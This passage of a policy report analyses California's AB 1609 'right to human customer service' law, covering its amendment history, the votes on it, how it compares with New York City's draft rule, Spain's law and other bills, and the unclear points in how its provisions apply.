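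*Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*, by the commentator Brinsa (2026), gives the most detailed account of the draft. Under the draft, a customer should be able to join the queue for a person in a single step, such as pressing 0, and get an estimate of the wait. If nobody is available or the queue is unreasonably long, the company may choose one of seven alternatives, including a contact form, an email address, the hours when agents work, and a chance to leave a message and request a callback.

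New York City's proposed rule is much weaker than some of the coverage suggested. Gold (2026) reported in *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot ‘doom loops’ in New York* that businesses would have to connect people to an agent quickly if a chatbot couldn't help them. By Brinsa's account, the customer with the missing sofa could press 0 and end up with an email address. If a company offered no route to a person, the city would presume a violation, but the company could try to rebut that presumption.

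The alternatives would still be an improvement for some customers. One anonymous commenter told the city that it took more than four minutes of yelling at an AI phone system to leave a message for a pharmacy. The commenter would have accepted voicemail instead of a direct line to a person.

The more original part of the proposal regulates the automated service itself. A company that promises customer service would commit a deceptive and unconscionable trade practice if it repeatedly and unreasonably sent people to menus that don't address their problem, or gave them irrelevant or wrong answers. A chatbot that kept sending the tracking link could therefore put the retailer in breach even if the customer never asked for a person. The other measures mostly depend on such a request, so they do little for customers who give up before finding out how to make one.

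Companies would also have to count, at least once a year, the automated conversations that solved the problem without a transfer and those with customers who had already used the system in the previous 72 hours. The second figure would help to identify companies like retailer B, whose containment rate hid the customers who gave up, but it would not include those who never came back.

The city justifies the rule by citing a 2023 Gartner survey in which chatbots resolved 58% of returns and cancellations but only 17% of billing disputes. If this is Gartner's small survey from the start of 2023, the percentages may be based on about 40 chatbot users or fewer. It is still plausible that chatbots resolve fewer billing disputes, since these usually need someone with the authority to return money.

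The fines are $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second and $3,500 for each one after that. Companies would also owe restitution to the customers they harmed, which could cost much more if many people lost refunds. The city scheduled a public hearing for November 19. Samuel Levine, the commissioner in charge, said the start date would depend on how many comments the city received, and companies would then get a transition period.

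### Bills and laws in the states

New York State legislators have introduced narrower bills. One Senate bill would have regulators measure the share of utility customers who ask for a person and get one within 30 seconds, the same as California's limit for its larger water companies. Another, S08874, would make businesses disclose AI at the customer's first contact with it and explain how to get human help, according to LegiPlex. A third, which covers state agencies but not companies, would give callers an immediate option to speak to a live representative. BillTrack50's *NY A08762* (2025) shows that bill in committee since January 2026.

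Maine and Utah have disclosure laws in force. Maine prohibits businesses from using a chatbot in a way that could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human, unless they give clear notice. Utah generally requires a business to disclose that a customer is dealing with AI if the customer asks. Neither law limits how long customers wait for a person.

Legislators in 37 states have introduced more than 120 bills on chatbots, according to a count by the Future of Privacy Forum that Sundaram cites. The laws that passed mostly require disclosure or protect children, and Sundaram found few, if any, that focus on customer service.

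New York City called its proposal the first of its kind 22 days after Newsom signed AB 1609. The city's claim is easier to defend for its ban on unhelpful automated answers. Spain passed its law nine months before California did, and companies there have to comply four days earlier. Before AB 1609, California had already promised food delivery customers a person and set answer times for some utilities. AB 1609 still appears to be the first US law to set a time limit for reaching a person at large companies in general.

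### How the measures compare

| Measure | What the customer gets | Time limit | Who must comply | Sanction | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFPB single-button rule | A way out of the phone menu | None | Banks and other financial companies | None announced | Announced in 2024, never adopted |
| Keep Call Centers in America Act | Transfer to a person in the US | "Immediately" | Businesses of any size that use AI or foreign agents | FTC penalties | In committee |
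| Spain's Law 10/2025 | A person, then a supervisor on request | Three minutes for 95% of requests | Basic services, and other companies above any one of three size limits | Penalties under consumer law | In force, with a deadline of December 28, 2026 |
| New York City's rule | A place in the queue, or an alternative | No fixed number of minutes | Any company doing business in the city | $525 to $3,500, plus restitution | Proposed |
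| AB 1609 | A person or an appointment | Good faith effort: 15 minutes, or one business day | Companies with over $500 million in revenue | Civil penalties, through public prosecutors only | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

An auditor can check compliance with Spain's 95% target from call records alone. Under AB 1609's good faith effort requirement, a company that connects customers late may still comply if its standards were commercially reasonable and designed to meet the limit, so a prosecutor would have to examine staffing plans and forecasts as well as waiting times. However, Spain's target sets no limit for the other 5% of requests, so a retailer with 10,000 requests a month could leave 500 customers waiting for hours and still meet it. AB 1609 requires a good faith effort for every customer who asks.

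On an ordinary day, though, Spain's standard is much harder to meet than California's. In the usual mathematical model of a call queue, calls arrive at random but at a steady average rate. Suppose one caller in five has to wait at all, and one in 20 waits more than three minutes. Then a quarter of those who wait are still waiting after three minutes, a quarter of those after six, and so on, leaving only about one caller in 5,000 after 15 minutes. Under these conditions, a company that met the Spanish standard would almost never exceed California's limit. The model fails when a storm delays thousands of deliveries and everyone calls at once. On such days, it matters greatly whether compliance depends on the number of late answers or on the company's preparation.

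The measures also differ in who decides what happens when no agent is free. AB 1609 lets the company offer an appointment instead of a connection within 15 minutes, and New York City would let it choose from a longer list of alternatives. In Spain, the customer is entitled to a person in real time, and the company may substitute a callback only when the customer wants a supervisor. Under California's new telephone order, a callback counts only if the caller accepts it. That seems the better design. Some people would prefer a fixed time tomorrow to an uncertain wait, but a customer whose bank card has just stopped working abroad would not, and the company can't easily tell which customers can wait.

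Only the Senate bill regulates where the agent works. AB 1609 counts any employee, contractor or representative as an agent, and Spain's law applies wherever the call center is. A location rule may protect American jobs, but it would also leave fewer people available to answer calls overnight. It would not give agents more authority, such as the power to issue refunds, which agents at the Indian call center that Dukes and Zhu studied lacked.

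## The bill in the California legislature, January to September 2026

Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur, a Democrat from Hollywood, introduced AB 1609 on January 20, 2026. His original bill would have given customers of large companies access to a person within five minutes. The law that Newsom signed eight months later requires a good faith effort to provide one within 15 minutes, and lets companies offer an appointment instead. Most of the bill's six rounds of amendments gave companies something they had asked for, but the April round also extended the bill to companies that have no chatbot. CalMatters, a nonprofit news organization, publishes every version of the bill on its Digital Democracy site, along with the committees' analyses and the votes.

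### Four hours on hold with a pharmacy

Zbur traces the bill to a phone call he made during the COVID-19 pandemic, when he was helping his mother get medication and the pharmacy didn't answer. He drove there with his phone still on hold and showed the staff that he had been waiting for four hours, according to ABC 10's *California Bill Proposes a 5-Minute Limit on Customer Service Hold Times* (2026). His story didn't involve a chatbot, which may be why the bill always limited hold times as well, even though its official subject is "customer service chatbots".

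District 9 of the Communications Workers of America (CWA) sponsored the bill. In California, a bill's sponsor is the outside group that proposes it and campaigns for it. In *Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur Introduces "Right to Human Customer Service" Act* (2026), the announcement from Zbur's office, district vice president Frank Arce said that many of the union's members work in customer service.

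The announcement described a detailed law that would require companies to provide a live representative by chat or phone within five minutes. The bill Zbur filed that day was only a placeholder, which declared the legislature's intent to pass such a law and listed eight aims. One aim was to make companies track their own compliance, including their waiting times, but it was dropped before the first hearing and no later version included it.

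### The case for customers and for jobs

The union argued that automated systems leave customers in repetitive loops or on hold, and sometimes cut them off, and that this can harm their health or employment. A coalition of unions gave the Senate Judiciary Committee examples, including patients who can't reach a pharmacist and people who miss hours of work dealing with a travel booking or checking the status of a prescription.

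In its April analysis, the Assembly Judiciary Committee cited a survey by the software company Qualtrics, in which nearly one in five people who had used AI for customer service saw no benefit from it. This is weak support for the bill, because it suggests that most of them did see some benefit. The committee also cited an estimate that the "annoyance economy" costs Americans $165 billion a year in lost time and wasted money, but it didn't calculate how much of that people would save by reaching a person faster.

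The union also argued that customer service chatbots threaten to displace workers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection agreed that the displacement was happening quickly, and noted that many of these jobs pay well and don't require a college degree. But the Assembly Appropriations Committee reported that it couldn't verify how many of the jobs Californians hold.

AB 1609 was always an indirect way to protect those jobs, because no version required the agent to be in California or even in the United States. Since April, the bill has also required companies to provide an agent only when a customer asks for one. If chatbots improve so much that few customers ask, companies will need few agents, and the law won't stop them from cutting the rest. The argument about customers is stronger in that case, because the right to a person would still help anyone whose problem the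 chatbot couldn't solve.

By late August, the Senate listed 13 organizations as supporters of the bill. Ten were unions or federations of unions. The others were an association of retired state employees, the Santa Monica Democratic Club, and TechEquity, which campaigns on the effects of technology. The list included no general consumer organization, even though the bill is about consumer rights.

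### The first full text

On March 19 Zbur replaced the placeholder with a full bill. It applied to any company with more than $500 million in annual revenue that made a customer service chatbot available to people in California. These companies would have to provide human support from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. every day and connect a customer to an agent within five minutes of a request. On phone calls, no single hold could last more than five minutes, and total hold time could not exceed ten minutes.

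If a chatbot answered a call, a stricter rule required the company to provide a person within five minutes of the start of the call, whether or not the caller asked for one. This was the only rule in any version of the bill that would have helped customers who give up before they find out how to ask. It would also have severely limited what a company could gain from a good voice bot, since a person had to be ready to join any call that lasted five minutes.

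The bill required online companies without a phone line to open one and publish the number. Smart speakers that answered customers' questions about goods and services counted as chatbots. A voice system had to say aloud that it wasn't human and repeat this on request. The summary at the head of the bill also mentioned a process for complaints from customers who couldn't reach an agent, but the bill's sections defined the word "complaint" and never used it again.

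The March text set strict limits but was lenient about penalties. A company would owe up to $10,000 per violation only if it had engaged in a "pattern or practice" of violations, so it would probably not have been penalized for violations confined to a single afternoon.

### Objections to five minutes

The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) led a coalition of trade groups against the bill. In an April letter, CalChamber (2026) called the duty to open a phone line unprecedented and complained that it applied to every type of problem and even to free services. A social network would have had to staff a phone line for millions of people who had never paid it anything. This was probably the coalition's best point, and Zbur conceded it within weeks.

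The coalition also argued that the phone is often a poor way to solve problems with an online account. An agent may need to verify who is calling by checking documents, which the caller can't send by voice. Companies also often record calls, so sensitive information ends up in the recordings. This argument is reasonable for locked accounts but weaker for missing deliveries, where an order number may be enough. Chatbots have security problems too. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited researchers who had tricked Lenovo's support chatbot into giving attackers access to live chats.

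Another complaint was that time limits would rush agents, who would then make mistakes. The bill limited how long customers wait, not how long they talk, but limits on waiting could still put pressure on agents to hurry. A new agent who needs a supervisor's help puts the customer on hold, and the March text allowed at most ten minutes of hold time in one call. Long conversations also keep other callers waiting, as the coalition pointed out, so a manager with too few agents may tell them to hurry. A company can avoid this by hiring more agents, so the objection was partly about cost.

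The cost of meeting the bill's time limits depends mainly on how much demand varies. The Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026), a comment the libertarian think tank sent to legislators on March 25, called the five- and ten-minute limits too rigid because the number of callers rises and falls. It also warned that gaps in enforcement would undermine the bill's goals. The California Manufacturers & Technology Association made a similar argument about its members, whose customers tend to call in bursts, for example after a supply problem. To meet a five-minute limit during a burst, it said, manufacturers would have to pay for staff they don't need the rest of the time. It added that questions about diagnostics or warranties often require an engineer, who is harder to have on call than an ordinary agent.

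### April: 15 minutes and good faith

Zbur changed the bill on April 14, two days before its first committee vote, to address many of these objections. Companies would now have to make a "good faith effort" to connect customers within 15 minutes of a request, and to keep holds under 15 minutes each and an hour in total. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection judged that the good faith standard significantly reduced the burden on companies.

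The same amendments limited the bill to paid services, removed smart speakers and replaced the fixed hours with ten hours a day within the company's own business hours. They shortened the disclosure rules and exempted phone services that comply with the state utility regulator's standards. They also ended the rule that a person had to join a chatbot's calls within five minutes, so callers would have to ask for a person.

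In three respects, however, the April text was tougher or at least broader than the March one:

- It dropped the condition that a company offer a chatbot. A company with nothing but an old phone menu and a long queue was now covered, which fits Zbur's experience with the pharmacy much better.
- It dropped the words "pattern or practice", so that a single violation could cost up to $10,000.
- It gave customers new choices. A customer who asked for an agent could choose between the earliest possible connection and a later appointment, and between text, email and telephone. The company also had to estimate how long she would wait.

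Letting customers choose to talk by phone partly undid one of the concessions. The bill no longer expressly required online companies to open a phone line, but they would need one anyway if every customer could choose to call. This may be why the coalition, when it thanked Zbur, said he had only partially addressed its concern.

Some of the legislature's summaries were wrong about the new text. The analyses by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection and for the Assembly floor vote still listed the chatbot condition. Both also described an exception, found in none of the published versions, for cases in which time pressure might lead to fraud. Assembly members who relied on these summaries would have thought the bill was narrower than it was.

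Outside groups were also responding to an outdated version of the bill. In the Assembly Judiciary Committee's April 21 analysis, the manufacturers still objected to the five-minute provision, and the Santa Monica Democratic Club still praised it.

That committee worried instead that the bill had become too vague to enforce easily. It suggested that Zbur define "good faith", "simple method" and "unforeseen circumstances", the last of which excused a company from liability. It still supported the bill, partly because only public prosecutors could sue, so companies would not face a large number of lawsuits over unclear terms.

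The Assembly passed the bill on May 27 by 56 votes to 16. Two days later, Zbur's office announced the vote in *Zbur Bill Guaranteeing Access to Human Customer Service Passes Assembly* (2026) and said the bill would give customers access to a person "within a reasonable period of time".

### June: the company gets the choice of an appointment

Before the Assembly vote, CalChamber's coalition was still asking for amendments to exempt lines that serve only employees or other businesses, lower the fines for isolated mistakes by agents, and remove the Attorney General's power to write regulations under the bill. It also wanted the bill to make clear that companies didn't have to offer phone support.

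The June 10 amendments granted nearly all of this. They exempted business lines, halved the maximum penalty for a first violation to $5,000 and removed the Attorney General's power. A company that had no phone support on January 1, 2026 would not have to add it if customers could promptly reach an agent another way. The amendments also removed customers' choice between text, email and telephone.

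Zbur also followed the Assembly Judiciary Committee's suggestion to define good faith, though in a way that helped companies. A company would satisfy the good-faith requirement by using "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" that it had designed and intended to achieve compliance. The coalition called this language critical. With the Attorney General's rulemaking power gone, no agency would define those standards, so the courts would have to.

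In April, the appointment was the customer's choice. On June 10, it became the company's option, but it had to fall within an hour of the request, or within the first hour of the next business day if less than an hour remained in the current one. The customer could also pick another day.

In a letter of June 15, CalChamber's coalition still opposed the bill's new text because of its costs and because it might make service worse (CalChamber, 2026). The coalition acknowledged that the longer limits and the good faith standard were improvements, but argued that a single set of time limits for all industries would keep companies from dealing first with urgent calls, such as reports of fraud.

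Zbur offered a further concession at the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee, which approved the bill 7–0 on June 22, with two members not voting. Under the text he published on June 25, a company could either connect the customer within 15 minutes or give her a specific appointment within one business day. This addresses the point about urgent calls quite well, since a bank can connect a fraud victim at once and give an appointment to someone with a question about a statement. However, nothing requires the bank to sort its customers that way.

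Suppose the customer with the missing sofa asks for a person at 10:00 on a Tuesday morning. The March text entitled her to one by 10:05. The April text required the retailer to try to connect her by 10:15, unless she preferred an appointment. The June 10 text allowed the retailer to offer her an appointment instead, normally for 11:00 at the latest. The text in place since June 25 allows the retailer to make her wait until Wednesday.

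The June 25 text also dropped the estimate of a caller's wait and the caller's right to pick another day. The estimate would have let callers decide whether to stay on the line or try again later, and it would have cost companies little because many phone systems can already produce one. New York City's draft rule would require such an estimate.

The June amendments also exempted two kinds of organization that customers often need to reach urgently. The June 10 amendments exempted nonprofit hospitals' communications about care and billing. On June 25, Zbur extended that exemption to other hospitals and added one for consumer reporting agencies, which compile people's credit records.

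### August: the last details

The Senate Appropriations Committee approved the bill on August 13 with another set of amendments. Companies would not have to connect customers to a person within 15 minutes if the request came by email, web form or voicemail. A company would meet its duty to let customers ask for a person if its system recognized "commonly understood commands, prompts, menu selections, or verbal requests". The amendments also added emergencies and power or computer outages to unforeseen circumstances as excuses, and exempted water utilities that comply with the state regulator's standards. With these changes, Zbur had at least partly clarified all three terms that the Assembly Judiciary Committee had questioned in April.

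An August 13 amendment moved the cutoff date in the exemption for companies without phone support from January 1, 2026, to January 1, 2027. The original date had already passed, so no company could close its phone line to qualify. Under the new date, a company could close its line before the end of 2026 and have no duty to reopen it, provided that customers could promptly reach an agent another way.

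Another amendment that day slightly favored customers. Companies previously had to disclose a chatbot if a reasonable person "would be misled" into thinking it human. The amendment changed this to "is likely to be misled", which should be easier for a prosecutor to prove.

On August 20, senators made two last changes. They tied a company's business hours to the hours when it normally provides customer service, whereas earlier versions had also counted the hours of its managers and administrators. They also allowed pharmacies to comply by returning a call within one business hour, a stricter limit than the one for other companies, which may take until the next business day.

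| Version | Time to reach a person | Appointment | Total hold time | Other main changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 20 | Five minutes (a statement of intent) | None | No limit | Aim of making companies track compliance |
| March 19 | Five minutes | None | Ten minutes | Covers companies with chatbots; phone line compulsory; smart speakers included; tracking dropped |
| April 14 | Good faith effort, 15 minutes | Customer may choose one | One hour | Chatbot condition dropped; paid services only; choice of channel and wait estimate added; single violations punishable |
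| June 10 | No change | Company may offer one, normally within an hour | One hour | Choice of channel and Attorney General's rulemaking dropped; good faith defined; first penalty halved; business lines exempt |
| June 25 | No change | Company may set one within one business day | One hour | Wait estimate and customer's choice of day dropped; more hospitals and credit agencies exempt |
| August 13 | No change, but email, web forms and voicemail excluded | No change | One hour | Ways of asking for a person clarified; emergencies listed; some water services exempt |
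| August 20 | No change | Pharmacies may instead call back within one business hour | One hour | Business hours tied to customer service hours |

GovTech's *California Lawmakers Consider 15-Minute Mandate for Reaching a Live Agent* described AB 1609 as a requirement to connect callers within 15 minutes, but since April the bill had required only a good faith effort to do so.

### Opponents who stayed opposed

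The concessions won over few of the bill's opponents. In mid-April, 16 organizations opposed it, and the state's bankers and credit unions opposed it unless Zbur amended it. From April 14 on, he amended it five more times, but the bankers and credit unions were still on the Senate's list of opponents in late August. By then the list had more than 20 names, including life insurers, car rental companies and theme parks. The only April opponent no longer on the list was the California Association of Realtors.

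Part of the explanation may be that some groups kept attacking provisions that were no longer in the bill. Internet Works, a trade group for internet companies, argued in April that a company offering a chatbot to even a few users would have to provide human support to all of them, including those who paid nothing. It said companies would therefore abandon useful AI and rely on help pages and forums. This was a fair criticism of the March text, but the April text covered companies with or without a chatbot, so a company could no longer avoid the bill by removing one. The limit to paid services addressed the rest of the complaint. Internet Works repeated the argument to the Senate Judiciary Committee in June and also objected to compulsory phone support, which the June 10 text had expressly ruled out for companies that did not offer it.

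Internet Works also objected in June to features still in the bill, including the 15-minute limits and the single standard for very different services. The Senate Judiciary Committee replied that the bill didn't prohibit chatbots, applied only to very large companies and exempted several kinds of company that other rules already cover. It added that AI chatbots have become common "and everybody hates them". That overstates the evidence, since Lunar reported satisfied customers. The committee approved the bill the same day by 11 votes to 1.

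On August 25, the Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group for software companies, argued that the bill's exemption for business customers should depend on whether a person is acting for a business, not on the channel they use. BSA's members sell mostly to other businesses and negotiate support terms in their contracts. The August 13 amendments had simplified the exemption, but it still covered only phone and chat lines reserved for business customers, and many companies serve everyone through the same line. For example, the exemption doesn't apply if an accountant reports a fault in her firm's software through a chat window that home users also use.

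This was a good argument, but it came five days after the Senate last amended the bill, and the text didn't change again. The bill defines a customer as a natural person living in California, which may give software companies another defense, because the customer is arguably the accountant's firm.

CalChamber's coalition never got an explicit right for companies to make customers try the automated system before asking for a person. It also failed to remove the time limits, though the definition of good faith made them much less of a risk for companies that plan sensibly. The analysis that senators received before the final vote still included the coalition's objection that the limits ignore surges in demand. However, that objection came from the coalition's comments on the June 10 text, and Zbur had since added the option of an appointment on the next business day, which is the bill's most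 direct answer to surges.

### The votes and the signature

| Date | Vote | For | Against | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 16 | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 9 | 4 | April 14 |
| April 21 | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9 | 3 | April 14 |
| May 14 | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 11 | 4 | April 14 |
| May 27 | Assembly floor | 56 | 16 | April 14 |
| June 22 | Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee | 7 | 0 | June 10, with changes agreed |
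| June 30 | Senate Judiciary Committee | 11 | 1 | June 25 |
| August 13 | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5 | 2 | June 25, with amendments |
| August 30 | Senate floor | 29 | 9 | August 20 |
| August 31 | Assembly floor, on the Senate's amendments | 58 | 18 | August 20 |

The bill never came close to losing a vote. It was probably most at risk in the two appropriations committees, each of which placed it on the "suspense file", a list of bills with significant costs that the committee holds back and decides on together. The year before, the Senate committee had stopped AB 410, which would have required bots to identify themselves. AB 1609 was cheaper than many bills. The Senate committee estimated that enforcing it would cost the state's Department of Justice at least a few hundred thousand dollars a year, or nothing if the Attorney General chose not to enforce it.

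The amendments seem to have changed few minds in the Assembly, which voted on the bill twice. In May, members voted 56 to 16 for a version that let customers choose how and when to talk to an agent. The August version, which left most of those choices to the company, passed 58 to 18. More members voted the second time, and each side gained two votes. The amendments may still have mattered in the Senate, which never voted on the stricter May version.

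The legislature sent the bill to Newsom on September 14, and he signed it on September 28 along with five other bills about everyday annoyances. One limits the volume of ads on podcast and music streaming services, and another lets 16- and 17-year-olds get a library card without a parent present. *Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards* (2026), a Newsroom America report, quotes him as saying "A little common sense goes a long way" and promising Californians "less time running in circles with customer service chatbots". In the quoted statement, he did not mention the jobs that the bill's sponsor had hoped to protect.

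## What the law requires when a customer asks for a person

AB 1609 sets out all of its requirements for companies in two sections of the Business and Professions Code. Section 22626 covers chatbots that pass for people, and section 22627 covers customers who want to reach a person. Companies must fully meet four of the six duties, but need only make a good faith effort to meet the two that set time limits.

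| Duty | Standard | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Don't represent a chatbot as human | Firm | Always |
| Disclose that a chatbot isn't human | Firm | When a reasonable person would probably take it for one |
| Provide a simple way to ask for an agent | Firm | During regular business hours, on every service channel |
| Post the customer service phone number | Firm | If the company sells online and has a phone line |
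| Connect the customer within 15 minutes, or set an appointment within one business day | Good faith effort | After the customer asks for an agent |
| Keep each hold to 15 minutes and total waiting to one hour | Good faith effort | After an agent answers |

A company can breach a firm duty even if it is careful. For example, if a software update removes the notice from a retailer's chat window, the retailer is in breach unless one of the law's excuses for emergencies and unforeseen events applies. But a late answer on a busy morning is not necessarily a breach.

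### Chatbots that seem human

Section 22626 starts with a flat ban on representing that a customer service chatbot is human. Unlike SB 1001, it does not require intent. If a customer asks a chatbot whether it is a person and it answers yes, the company has probably broken the law, even if nobody programmed that answer.

A company has to disclose that its chatbot is automated only if a reasonable person is "likely to be misled" into thinking it is human. A chat window with a woman's name, a photograph and a row of dots that imitates typing would probably meet that test. A window with a cartoon robot and the heading "automated assistant" probably wouldn't, although the chatbot still must not claim to be a person. The more human a voice bot sounds, the more likely it is that the company has to disclose it.

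The notice must be clear and conspicuous, and the company must give it in the medium of the conversation. A voice bot, for example, has to identify itself aloud rather than in a line on the company's website. The notice must also convey that the chatbot is "artificially generated and not human". It is doubtful whether "virtual assistant" is enough, because some remote workers have that job title.

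The law doesn't specify when the notice must appear or whether the company has to repeat it. This could matter in a conversation that switches between software and people, as some of the chats on Taobao did. The company doesn't have to announce that a person has taken over. But if the chatbot resumes after the person leaves, the customer may well believe she is still talking to the person, and the company would then probably have to tell her she isn't.

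These rules apply at all hours. They cover only chatbots, so a keypress menu with a recorded human voice does not require a notice.

### How a customer can ask

Section 22627 requires a "simple customer service feature" that lets customers ask for an agent, on every platform where the company provides customer service. Since the August amendments, any commonly understood way of asking is enough, so typing "agent", clicking a button, pressing 0 or saying "representative" should all qualify. The list of methods in the text on GovBuddy ends with "or verbal requests", which suggests a company needs to offer only one of them. A phone menu that accepts keypresses probably doesn't have to recognize speech too.

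It is unclear whether the company has to tell customers that the feature exists. Until August 13, the bill required the feature to be "clear and conspicuous" as well as simple, but that day's amendments deleted the quoted words, according to the versions published by CalMatters. The same words remain in the rules on chatbot notices and phone numbers, which makes it harder to argue that the feature must be conspicuous too. A phone system that transfers anyone who says "agent", but never tells callers they can say it, may therefore comply. This gap is serious because it leaves out people like the 250 customers of retailer B who gave up without finding out how to ask.

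The law doesn't expressly let companies make customers try the chatbot first. A chatbot may respond to a request for an agent by offering to try one more thing, but the 15-minute period runs from the request. The request counts only if the customer makes it through the feature the company provides. If she says "agent" to a phone menu that accepts only keypresses, the company can argue that she hasn't yet made a request.

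A company that sells online and has a customer service phone line must post the number "clearly and conspicuously" on its website. The law doesn't specify a page, but a number that customers find only after clicking through five help articles would be hard to defend as conspicuous. The law doesn't require a company to add a service channel that it didn't offer on January 1, 2027.

### Which hours count

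A company must let customers ask for an agent during at least its regular business hours. The law defines these as the hours when the company customarily maintains "customer-service functions", except on state and federal holidays and on days when the business is ordinarily closed. The definition "includes" ten hours a day over a five-day week (50 hours) or eight hours a day over a seven-day week (56 hours).

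It is unclear whether those figures are minimums or just examples of acceptable schedules. A company whose agents are available from nine to five, Monday to Friday, would have to add ten hours a week if they are minimums, but could keep its 40-hour schedule if they are examples. The definition begins with the hours a company customarily keeps, which favors treating the figures as examples, but only a schedule of at least 50 hours a week would satisfy both readings.

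A chatbot is arguably a customer service function, so a company that runs one around the clock might have 24-hour regular business hours. Legislators are very unlikely to have intended this, because the ten-hour schedule would then be useless to any such company. Even if a court accepted the argument, the company could answer a request made at 3 a.m. with an appointment for the next business day.

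The law doesn't specify a time zone. If a company's agents work in New York from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m., they are available ten hours a day, but for customers in California those hours are 5 a.m. to 3 p.m.

The law takes effect on Friday, January 1, 2027, which is a holiday. A company that closes on weekends will have its first regular business hours under the law on Monday, January 4. But its chatbot must identify itself starting January 1 if people are likely to mistake it for a human.

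### Fifteen minutes or an appointment

When a customer asks for a person, the company must make a good faith effort either to connect them within 15 minutes or to schedule an appointment that falls within one business day. News reports and summaries often leave out part of this. *Customer Service Wait Times* (Lee, 2026) describes the law as requiring large companies to connect customers to live agents within 15 minutes, which omits both good faith and the appointment. GovBuddy's summary, which appears above the text of the statute, makes the same mistake. An Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026) includes the appointment but states that the company "must" meet the request. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) gives companies 15 minutes to connect the customer or book a callback, but the law sets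 a deadline only for the appointment itself, not for booking it. The short account of the governor's announcement in *Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards* includes both the good faith effort and the appointment.

The company appears free to choose between connecting a customer within 15 minutes and giving them an appointment for the next business day. The law requires it to try to provide "one of the following" and gives the customer no say. Zbur later removed the June 10 wording that expressly left the choice to the business, but he didn't restore the customer's right to choose. It seems that a retailer could give every customer an appointment and never try to connect anyone within 15 minutes.

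The company can also choose the time of the appointment and how the agent contacts the customer. Someone who used chat because she can't talk at work may get a phone call there. The time must be specific, such as 2:15 p.m. rather than just "tomorrow." A window from 2 to 4 p.m. may or may not qualify.

The company does not have to choose between the two options at the outset. If a customer has waited 40 minutes on the phone when a recording offers her an appointment at two o'clock the next day, the company has failed to connect her within 15 minutes, but it can argue that it provided the alternative. If that argument works, a company could keep callers in a long queue and offer appointments only to those still waiting at the end.

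The law has no rule about missed appointments. If no agent calls at the agreed time, a prosecutor could argue that the company never provided an appointment, since the law describes one as a time at which an agent "will call or connect". The company could reply that it made a good faith effort but the previous call ran late. The customer gets no automatic second appointment or place at the front of the queue. She has to ask again, which presumably gives the company another 15 minutes or another business day.

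A Slashdot commenter predicted that companies will schedule a call for the next day and then claim the customer didn't pick up. Phone records should usually settle such a dispute, but AB 1609 doesn't require companies to keep them.

### The one-hour callback for pharmacies

The Senate Judiciary Committee added to the confusion in June with an analysis that gave two different time limits for an appointment. The opening summary gave one hour, while the detailed description correctly gave one business day. The one-hour limit came from the June 10 version of the bill, which the legislature had already replaced. In the law as signed, the only one-hour limit on callbacks applies to businesses subject to section 1707.2 of Title 16 of the California Code of Regulations, which sets out when pharmacists must advise patients.

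Part of that regulation protects patients who aren't at the pharmacy counter, such as those who get their medication by mail. The proposed text in the California State Board of Pharmacy's *Discussion and Consideration of Board Approved Regulations* (2019) required a pharmacist to be available to them by phone at least six days and 40 hours a week. The pharmacist had to be available within an average of ten minutes, unless the pharmacy scheduled a return call within one business hour. The amendments took effect on October 1, 2020, according to the history note in the California Code of Regulations' *Duty to Consult*.

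A limit on the average wait still allows one patient to wait an hour if enough others get through immediately. One pharmacist doubted that pharmacies could measure the average. The board's staff replied that each pharmacy could choose its own method and that the rule didn't require records.

Under AB 1609, a pharmacy business may choose to satisfy the time limits by returning a phone call within one business hour. This is stricter than a limit of one business day, but the pharmacy doesn't have to set a specific time, as it would for an appointment, and it can use one callback system for both AB 1609 and the pharmacy rule. AB 1609 leaves duties under other laws in place, so a pharmacy can't use the Act's next-day appointment to delay advice that the pharmacy rule requires sooner.

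Any large business subject to the pharmacy rule may use the one-hour callback, and the law doesn't limit it to calls about medication. A warehouse chain that runs pharmacies could therefore argue that it may use the callback when a customer calls about a missing sofa.

### Holds after an agent answers

Once an agent answers, the company must make a good faith effort not to keep the customer on hold, or make her wait, for more than 15 minutes at a time. Without this requirement, a company could satisfy the connection rule by having an agent pick up after 14 minutes and immediately put the customer on hold for half an hour. The words "made to wait" probably also cover live chats, such as when an agent stops replying for 20 minutes.

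The company must also try to keep "cumulative hold or wait times or escalation queues" to one hour. An escalation queue is the wait for a supervisor or specialist after the first agent transfers the customer.

The law doesn't make clear whether the first wait, between the request and the connection, counts towards the one-hour limit. The phrase "after connection with a customer service agent" applies to the 15-minute limit on each hold, and the law sets no starting point for the hour. The official summary printed with the law describes a duty to limit "initial and cumulative" hold times, which suggests that the first wait counts. But if the hour covered all the time since the request, a company that offered an appointment for the next day would always exceed it. The hour must therefore either cover only time spent waiting on the line or in the chat, or start when the agent answers. A company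 that keeps within an hour counted from the request meets the limit under either reading.

It is also unclear whether the hour restarts if the call drops after 50 minutes of waiting and the customer phones again. The June 10 version applied the hour to "a call", which would have let the company restart it. Later versions dropped those words, so a prosecutor could argue that the hour covers all calls about the same problem.

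### Three requests by the clock

Suppose the customer with the missing sofa opens the retailer's chat window and asks for an agent at 4:50 p.m. on Friday, January 15, 2027. The retailer's agents work from 7 a.m. to 5 p.m., Monday to Friday. If the retailer chooses to connect her, it should do so by 5:05, five minutes after the agents' workday ends. The law doesn't specify whether an agent has to stay late, but the retailer can give her an appointment instead. Monday is Martin Luther King Jr. Day, so the next business day is Tuesday. The appointment can be as late as 4:50 p.m. on Tuesday, four days after she asked, or perhaps 5 p.m. if "one business day" runs to the close of business.

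Now suppose that she phones instead, on an ordinary Wednesday:

| Time | What happens | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | She asks for an agent | |
| 10:14 | An agent answers | 14 minutes |
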